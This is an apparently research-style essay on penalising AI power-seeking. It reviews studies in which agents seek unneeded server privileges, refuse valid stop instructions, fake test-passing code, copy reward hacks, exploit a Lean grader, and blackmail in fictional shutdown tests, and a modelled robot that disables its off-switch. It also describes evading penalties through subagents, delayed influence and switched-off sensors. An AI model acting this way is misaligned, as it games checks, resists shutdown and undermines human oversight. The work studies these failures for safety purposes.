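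The choice of q still matters. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was overrated and had a true value of −10. With q at 10%, the quantilizer picks such a plan 1% of the time, and the expected true value is about 1.6. With q at 1%, it picks one 10% of the time, and the expected true value is 1.4. With q at 0.1%, it always picks one, and the expected true value is −10. To choose q, designers need to know roughly how often ordinary behaviour is disastrous, but not how the disasters happen.

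Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit because it can only choose among the n actions it has drawn, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as before. A best-of-100 search therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q at 1%. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since training can make a very rare action common.

The bound weakens when an agent makes many choices. If it picks ten actions in a row, each with q at 1%, a particular sequence of ten can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was. An agent that seeks power gradually needs such a sequence. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but the designers then need a source of complete plans that are usually safe.

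A quantilizer also can't do much better than the best ordinary behaviour, which limits its use for tasks that people find very hard. And it is unclear how developers would build one for complex work. In a discussion of risk-averse AI under a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, one participant called the idea cool but said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

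## Whether current AI agents look for unmeasured influence

Early stopping and quantilizers are worth their drawbacks only if AI agents would otherwise find ways around a penalty. Yudkowsky's argument requires an agent that chooses plans for their consequences, in a world with too many possible plans for anyone to list. Agents that write software and use the internet already act in such a world. Whether they search it for ways to gain power is harder to tell, and experiments have only partly tested this.

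### Power in text games

The earliest large test was MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The agent reads a scene and picks an action from a menu. Annotators marked how the scenes affected four kinds of power: physical energy, money, influence over other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score adds up these effects over a whole game. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained only to earn reward achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often.

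Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained their own agents on ten of the games and compared two ways of restraining them. The first, an "artificial conscience", lowers an action's estimated value during training if a language model predicts that the action is harmful or power-seeking. The second leaves the trained agent unchanged and steers it during play by combining its preferences with the output of a classifier that recognizes one kind of bad behaviour.

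| Agent | Power (random play = 100) | Points, as a share of those available |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 100 | 12% |
| Trained for reward only | 164 | 30% |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 106 | 28% |
| Steered, with half the weight on the classifier | 96 | 16% |
| Steered by the classifier alone | 88 | 12% |

The artificial conscience, a rough power penalty, removed about nine tenths of the extra power that training for reward had produced, and the agent lost only 7% of its points. Steering reduced power further, but an agent steered by the classifier alone earned no more points than one choosing at random.

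Steering against one kind of behaviour also changed others. Agents that did less killing and physical harm usually sought less power too, but they tended to deceive and spy more. This resembles a move to the nearest unblocked strategy, but Mujtaba and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the games often offer a milder offence as the alternative to a serious one.

The games show that power can come with reward even if nobody asks for it. They are a weak test of evasion, because the agent can only choose actions from a menu. The classifiers also learned from the same kind of annotations that determined the scores, so any power the annotators overlooked would be missing from both.

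### Power-seeking on a server

Newer tests, which give language models real tools, have to separate an agent's inclination to seek power from its ability to do so. A general measure of influence may not help with that. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that empowerment, one such measure, closely tracks average task performance, so a high score may only mean that the agent is competent.

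In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) instead looked for models taking power that a task did not require. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server and gave them 2,800 tasks in total, in runs of ten. One task was to create an account called "auditor" that could only read log files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access to the server would be seeking power. Another language model judged the records, and people checked the cases it flagged.

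The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with every other model below 2%. Gemini's rate may be too high, because it could see the names of later tasks in the queue and often started on them without instructions, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues attributed some of this to confusion rather than strategy. When they told Gemini to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged every run, so the judge could detect at least blatant cases.

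These low rates depend on what the researchers counted. They tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. They also recorded refusals to stop work separately, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. When the models received a security alert with the correct code and an instruction to abandon their task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60 to 70% of runs and GPT-5.2 in about 40%. Both doubted that the alert was genuine. Claude argued that an attacker could have copied the code, which is a reasonable suspicion for a system that receives forged instructions. Even so, a designer who wants to know whether people could stop these models would learn more from the refusals than from the power-seeking score.

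Agents sought power more often in tasks that took longer. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, but it was clear only in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini's confusion may explain part of it.

Persistence also seemed to matter for cheating, which is different from seeking power. GPT-5-mini could not compile a database program, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Grok 4 Fast behaved like an evader for which searching takes a lot of effort. It usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns. It never opened the test files and almost never cheated, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed up to 75%.

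The seven models are older than the best now in use, and ten short tasks give an agent little time to accumulate influence. The tasks could also be solved honestly without extra power. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes a harsher test with 80 invented tools, in which obstacles such as a "Permission Denied" message mean the agent must either fail or take access it should not have. Such a test can show what an agent does under pressure, but not how often that pressure arises in ordinary work.

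### Training on the test

If a model does badly on tests like these, its developers can train it on similar cases. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments on one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4. In three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

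The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic used similar training for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

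The training changed the behaviour that the researchers measured and left much of the rest unchanged, so a gap appeared without any agent having to look for one. A penalty on power could fail in the same way. An agent trained not to keep spare passwords might pass a test for spare passwords while still collecting favours or making its users dependent on it, and the good result would make its developers less likely to check for these other kinds of influence.

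Another kind of training carried over better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives careful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved behaviour in the wider audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

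This suggests that a system can learn restraint that extends beyond the cases its designers measured. It doesn't prove that the restraint covers everything, because the wider audit was finite too. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't know whether the methods will work as well on more capable ones.

### How a cheat spreads

Agents that share their work may not each have to find a loophole themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, roughly 16,000 of which were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

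Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code that gave special answers to the test inputs and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
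| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |

The cheat was easy to find because the test file contained the answer that the faulty test expected. Cheating seems to have spread mainly because agents became more willing to use it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but only 68% did so when a line was added about an audit that had reversed the decision. Seeing a method that worked probably also helped, since many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected.

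Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The habit did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

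Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how exploits spread than of how agents discover them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an exploit that nobody planted. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The grader blocked four commands that could be used to cheat, but one agent noticed that it did not block a command for redefining symbols, which could turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

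That agent did what Yudkowsky predicts and found a route that the prohibition did not cover. But it gained a better score, not lasting influence. These results are evidence about how agents treat a faulty measure, but they don't establish that agents want power. If an agent did find an unmeasured channel of influence, other agents that would never have searched for it could learn about it from a shared record.

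### What the sceptics dispute

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Anecdotes such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan excited researchers at the time. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting its signs without realizing it.

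Summerfield and colleagues find that much of the evidence for scheming and power-seeking relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions or rests on unclear theories. For example, a study of models cheating at chess defined cheating broadly enough to include an unexpected move that might have been a mistake. They also question tests in which a model is told to pursue a goal at all costs and then ordered to shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems.

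Some newer work answers part of this criticism. Vaid compared agents that saw the same cheat with different labels, and Azarm and colleagues reported how often power-seeking occurred, including in runs without any threat of termination. Summerfield and colleagues criticize the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's tests as contrived. The scenario can't show how often models would blackmail people in real life, but it is useful for comparing two kinds of training on the same model, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

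The theoretical case for power-seeking has critics too. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent may pursue power, and that it may pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The first does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

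Thorstad argues that Turner's theorem is too narrow to support the argument for catastrophe. The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and it covers most possible reward functions, whereas designers choose theirs with some care. He also objects to models that assume an agent is intelligent enough to take over the world but too simple to understand why it shouldn't.

These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts. But a power penalty can fail long before an agent takes over the world. It fails if the agent gains somewhat more influence than its designers intended, which only requires that power be useful for the task.

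Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. In his model, an agent whose goals are drawn at random is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more than the other position. This definition, like Oberman's, leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

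His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

| The agent's goal | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Achieve one particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

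The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B. If a penalty rates one position as less powerful than the other, the agent that already preferred that position gets it with a smaller penalty.

The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. It is weaker in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Today's agents are in the second situation, so Tarsney's argument gives little basis for predicting what they will do now.

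### Whether the measure has to be flawless

Thorstad suggests that simple fixes might prevent the worst outcomes. One is to have an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by that estimate. But the estimate is another proxy, and a strong optimizer could exploit its errors too.

Turner once worked on repairing such measures, but came to think it was a mistake to build agents that need them. He objects to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them, and to designs that search every possible plan for the highest-valued one. Both reward the system for finding plans that the grader overrates, and Turner doubts that anyone can make a grader without such errors. He concludes that designers should avoid these designs, and that alignment does not have to involve this problem.

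People often pursue what they value without searching in this way. A treasurer who wants honest accounts does not imagine every possible set of books and pick the one an auditor would like best. Similarly, an agent that has learned to take no more access than it needs might hesitate over a new kind of access that nobody listed. It could still plan, for example by searching thoroughly for the cheapest way to ship a parcel, without also searching for plans that would fool its own judgment.

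The objection is strongest against the idea that any flaw in a measure must be fatal. An agent's learned restraint can be slightly wrong in many situations without the agent looking for the one where it is most wrong. Such an agent is more like the limited searches in the reward-model experiments, for which an imperfect proxy worked well.

One reply is that the training process may search for gaps in the measure even if the trained agent does not. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers systems that rely on a second, flawed model. The main system is more likely to exploit the second model's flaws if it is optimized against that model's output, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output. The risk also depends on the main system's ability and computing power. A learned power penalty used as a training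 signal falls into the riskier group, while a separate tool that only inspects the finished system may not.

Developers also have reasons to make agents search harder. An agent that tries more plans will often do better at difficult tasks, and a company whose agent gives up early may lose customers to one whose agent persists. The results from the simulated server fit this concern, since the model that gave up soonest was the most honest but left most of its tasks unfinished. In Vaid's experiments, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after being told in one sentence that code passing the tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Directing an agent's attention to the grader may therefore be enough to cause some of the behaviour Turner wants to avoid.

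The advice conversations are better evidence for Turner's side, because they improved the model's behavior in situations it hadn't been trained on. But Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training environments encouraged that.

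## Richer measures: learned penalties and metrics of human power

Patching a penalty one channel at a time covers only the channels that designers already know about, and each patch can open new gaps. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required every fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers slowed the swap, but Lenat wrote that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

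### Learning the rule behind the corrections

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong suggested that a system could work out what its patches have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and they forbid those too. After a few corrections, the robot should conclude that it must not break any vase. Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any room and any light.

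Armstrong hoped for much broader lessons. Suppose the designers tell the robot not to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey orders from someone who is drunk. Ideally, it would infer from these corrections that it must not imprison small children. Similarly, an agent corrected for keeping spare passwords and for borrowing money it did not need might learn not to collect favours. Armstrong left open whether an agent could learn this much from any set of examples.

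This kind of learning works only if the rule the system finds simplest is the one its designers meant. A commenter on Armstrong's post was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the argument fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, for example, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button. Similarly, "avoid whatever makes the designers object" fits every correction, and an agent could follow that rule by hiding what it does or by persuading the designers not to object. Armstrong worried that the system might just learn to manipulate people.

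People also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Nobody would have objected to any single message from Oberman's adviser, which built up reliance by recommending what people were about to do anyway. A learned penalty can cover failures similar to those people have seen, but it may not penalize a kind of influence that nobody has complained about.

In his Arbital article on the nearest unblocked strategy, Yudkowsky argues that labelled examples are unlikely to pin down the concept along every dimension in which a plan could go wrong. He points out that people have a single word, "poisonous", for a very complicated set of molecules. The instruction "Do this, but not in some strange and harmful way" likewise sounds simple but rules out a complicated set of plans.

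His argument is about everything people value, and power alone may be easier to learn. In Turner's gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to detect a side effect nobody had listed. Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples with good reasoning changed a model's behaviour far more than examples alone, so labels are not the only way to convey a rule. But neither experiment tested a learned rule against a strong optimizer.

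### Permitting only approved kinds of plan

Yudkowsky would rather have designers say what a system may do. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes -1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. A conservative learner prefers "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which is almost as simple and stays much closer to the examples.

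The same preference could keep a system from making poisonous food. If designers show it five burritos and five other objects, the simplest concept of a burrito may allow botulinum toxin, because none of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. If they add one as a counterexample, the system might use ricin instead, and then radioactive iodine once ricin is ruled out. A conservative concept excludes all three, since none of the approved burritos contained them.

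Conservatism in planning means staying close to methods that people have approved. To make a burrito, the system would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could invent a machine that assembled burritos from molecules. Such an agent would not build Armstrong's subagent unless its approved plans included similar constructions. Approved lists therefore close the gap left by channels nobody thought of, because they forbid anything unfamiliar by default.

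This approach makes an AI less useful. If an AI in a computer game has watched people push a box across a room, it will stay on the ground even if it can fly. That does little harm in a game, but people often want a capable system because it might find a method they had missed. Yudkowsky suggests that the system could propose an unusual step for a person to check. This recovers some of the usefulness, but the person has to understand the step, and an agent that proposes many unusual steps will tire its reviewers.

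Familiar methods can also be harmful. Yudkowsky notes that a conservative system told to produce smiles might give people heroin, because heroin is an existing drug. Approving each step is also not the same as approving the plan. Twenty approved kinds of step can be arranged into about ten trillion ten-step plans, far too many for anyone to inspect. An agent could come to dominate a town through ordinary hiring, borrowing and buying, as a company can.

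Yudkowsky also warns that a strong optimizer may find loopholes in the definition of "conservative". As a remedy, he considers treating a plan as exceptional if it is the only approved plan with some special property that the search was looking for. But every plan the system makes has at least one special property, which is that the system made it.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing, does not depend on anyone's examples. Engineers define the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, as the most information it can reliably carry. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, apply this to an agent by treating its actions as the input and what its sensors later register as the output:

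empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of H(S) − H(S given A)

Here A is the action and S is the later sensor reading. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose an agent has four actions, each of which always leads to a different outcome. If it chooses each action equally often, the four outcomes are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. In general, when every action has one definite outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. If two of the four actions led to the same outcome, empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

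The maximum in the definition is important. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions that have only two distinct effects, one of which comes from a single action. Choosing actions at random would carry only about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent could choose the unusual action half the time. Designers who used the figure for random choice, which is easier to compute, would hardly notice one dangerous action among a hundred harmless ones.

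Empowerment measures every kind of influence in the same way. Salge and colleagues give the examples of money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. A penalty on an AI system's empowerment could therefore cover a channel of influence that nobody had listed, provided the designers' model of the world included that channel's effects.

However, the measure counts outcomes regardless of their importance, so the button that cuts off electricity to a million houses scores no higher than a lamp switch. If the agent could set the lamp to any of 1,024 colours, it would score 10 bits. The penalty would then be ten times as large for the lamp as for the button, so the search would favour plans with a few important options over plans with many trivial ones.

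The calculation can miss an agent's power in two more ways. The original definition counts only effects that the agent can sense, so an agent might lower its score by switching off a camera while keeping its ability to act. Using the state of the world instead of sensor readings fixes this. The calculation also covers only a fixed number of future steps, so if it covers ten, an agent can arrange for its influence to arrive on the eleventh.

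Using empowerment to help people has the same problem with importance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can choose an interface that controls many irrelevant details over one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. In simulations of randomly generated situations, empowerment was correlated with measures based on goals, but the situation with the highest empowerment also scored highest on those measures only about half the time.

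### What people can still do

Heitzig and Potham measure people's power rather than the AI system's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) introduced their metric, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a revised version from explicit axioms.

The calculation begins with a list of goals that a person might have. For each one, the system estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they pursued it, reduced for delay. This resembles Turner's use of auxiliary goals, except that the abilities belong to people. The system never guesses which goal a person actually has. It combines the estimates as

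individual power = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all the goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives extra credit for goals that people can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. The form of the equation follows from the axioms. For example, one axiom requires that delaying every goal equally not change which of two situations ranks higher, which leads to the exponent. Another requires that a person's power in two unconnected situations add up, which leads to the logarithm.

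The table compares the metric with empowerment for a person at a machine, with ζ at 2 and each outcome counted as one goal.

| What the machine's buttons do | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each with its own definite outcome | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two buttons, each tossing a coin between two outcomes of its own | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four buttons with definite outcomes but every label wrong | 2 bits | None, if the person trusts the labels |

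Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the case of wrong labels to show that a person's actions can carry plenty of information without achieving anything the person wants.

To combine people, the 2026 version uses

total power = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all the people)

where a larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, roughly one free choice between two things. The total is 0. If one of them loses that choice, the total falls below 0 however much power the other gains.

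This protection is weaker in a larger group. With three people and the same ξ, the other two people's gains outweigh one person's loss if each of the two rises from 1 bit to a little over 2. Heitzig and Potham prove a general condition under which ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last bit from being traded for gains by a million others who each start with 1 bit.

A similar formula combines people's power across time, giving heavy weight to periods when they have very little, even if they have a lot at other times. Later periods count somewhat less than earlier ones. The last step combines possible futures and gives extra weight to the bad ones.

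### Why a hidden route would register

Armstrong's subagent escaped the penalty because it left the first agent's abilities unchanged. It could not escape this metric in the same way, because the metric, like Germany's reformed disclosure rule, counts an arrangement by its effect. Locking a door makes the people behind it less likely to reach goals on the other side, so their measured power falls whether the first agent or the subagent locked it. The same is true of influence through money or persuasion.

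A metric of human power still works only if the AI system's actions affect that power and the system predicts the effect. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI system that does research and shares its findings with people, who understand only some of them. The people gain power, but the system may gain more, and the metric does not record the difference. A system could acquire a great deal of influence this way before anyone's options shrank. A penalty on the system's own power would cover some of that influence. The two measures would work well in an ensemble because they make different kinds of mistakes.

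Heitzig and Potham mainly discuss a system that tries to increase human power, but designers could also use the metric as a limit. In one version, the system could pursue an ordinary task but take an action only if it expects long-term human power to stay at or above the present level.

They do not want a system to maximize the metric fully, because the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and full maximization could then do the kind of harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Their system chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best. With its strength of maximization set to 5, it is 32 times as likely to pick one action as another that scores one bit lower. This limits the damage from a mistaken estimate, but the system still favours whatever the metric overrates.

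### Behaviour the metric would produce

The evidence so far comes from small mathematical models and one simulation. In the simulation, a robot and a person shared a grid with a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Judging by the models, such a system would allow for human error. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With 100 options, the person's empowerment is 6.6 bits but their individual power is 1.5. Reducing the number of options to 19 raises individual power to its maximum of 2.4 bits but lowers empowerment to 4.2.

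In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time would also benefit from being asked to confirm each order. One request raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but a second lowers it slightly because of the delay. The system would also commit in advance to how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better when they know this.

The results for off-switches are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. In one calculation, the robot's help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100. If there was also a real chance that the person would destroy the robot, it left the pause button working only when it expected the person to press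 it on fewer than about one in eleven occasions.

A power penalty is partly meant to prevent this kind of resistance. Here the robot resists because the metric counts its help as part of people's power, so the more they rely on it, the more power they appear to lose by switching it off. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down or become corrupted at any time, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. They have not yet shown how well this works in practice.

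### Goals and beliefs inside the metric

To estimate C, the system needs a model of how people would pursue each goal, including their mistakes, habits and beliefs about one another. An error in that model can hide a loss of power. If an AI system takes over a hospital's appointments and its model assumes that patients can easily appeal, the metric will show little change even if nobody answers the appeals. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" models of this sort. They also expect that the system might mislead people about one another's behavior when false beliefs would help them coordinate.

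The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose it contains 1,000 goals about the colour of a person's wallpaper and two about the result of a vote, and the person can achieve any of them. Individual power is log₂ 1,002. If the person loses the ability to achieve one of the two results, individual power falls by about 0.001 bits. Like empowerment, the metric doesn't account for how important each goal is, because it gives every goal on the list the same weight.

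Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list could be distorted or manipulated, since some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their remedies is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the result would depend on how finely the system's model divides the world into states. Designers could give important goals more weight, but they would have to decide which ones are important, the kind of judgment the method was supposed to avoid.

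Records of what happens to people could provide a check on the system's own estimates. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people achieve a goal when they pursue it than they would by chance. If this difference shrinks after a system is introduced, its users may be losing power even if its model predicts otherwise. The check covers only the people and goals in the records.

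### People the measure leaves out

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts of a simulated five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. Each layout contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way.

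They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers then estimated the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

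| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any fall, however small, as disempowerment. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it hindered them would therefore score about 50%. Most of these figures are thus weak evidence of a general tendency to disempower, though the 96% is much stronger evidence.

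In that condition, when the user was nearby, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. To keep the calculation simple, the measure of the user's empowerment assumed that everyone else moved at random. An assistant maximizing it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them, so if Yang and colleagues are right, the simplification incidentally protected the bystander.

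The assistants could harm bystanders without freezing them. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal, because it could not pull the boxes back. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner, since the user never needed to go there. Neither assistant's objective involved harming the bystander.

The obvious repair is to have the assistant maximize both people's empowerment. In a further test with 110 layouts, an assistant maximizing only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved significantly fewer goals. The researchers say there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

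Heitzig and Potham's formula for total power gives the most weight to the people who have the least power. But it can protect only the people it includes, and the system needs a model of what each of them can do. A delivery company could list its customers and drivers fairly easily, but it would have more trouble listing everyone who uses the pavements its robots travel on.
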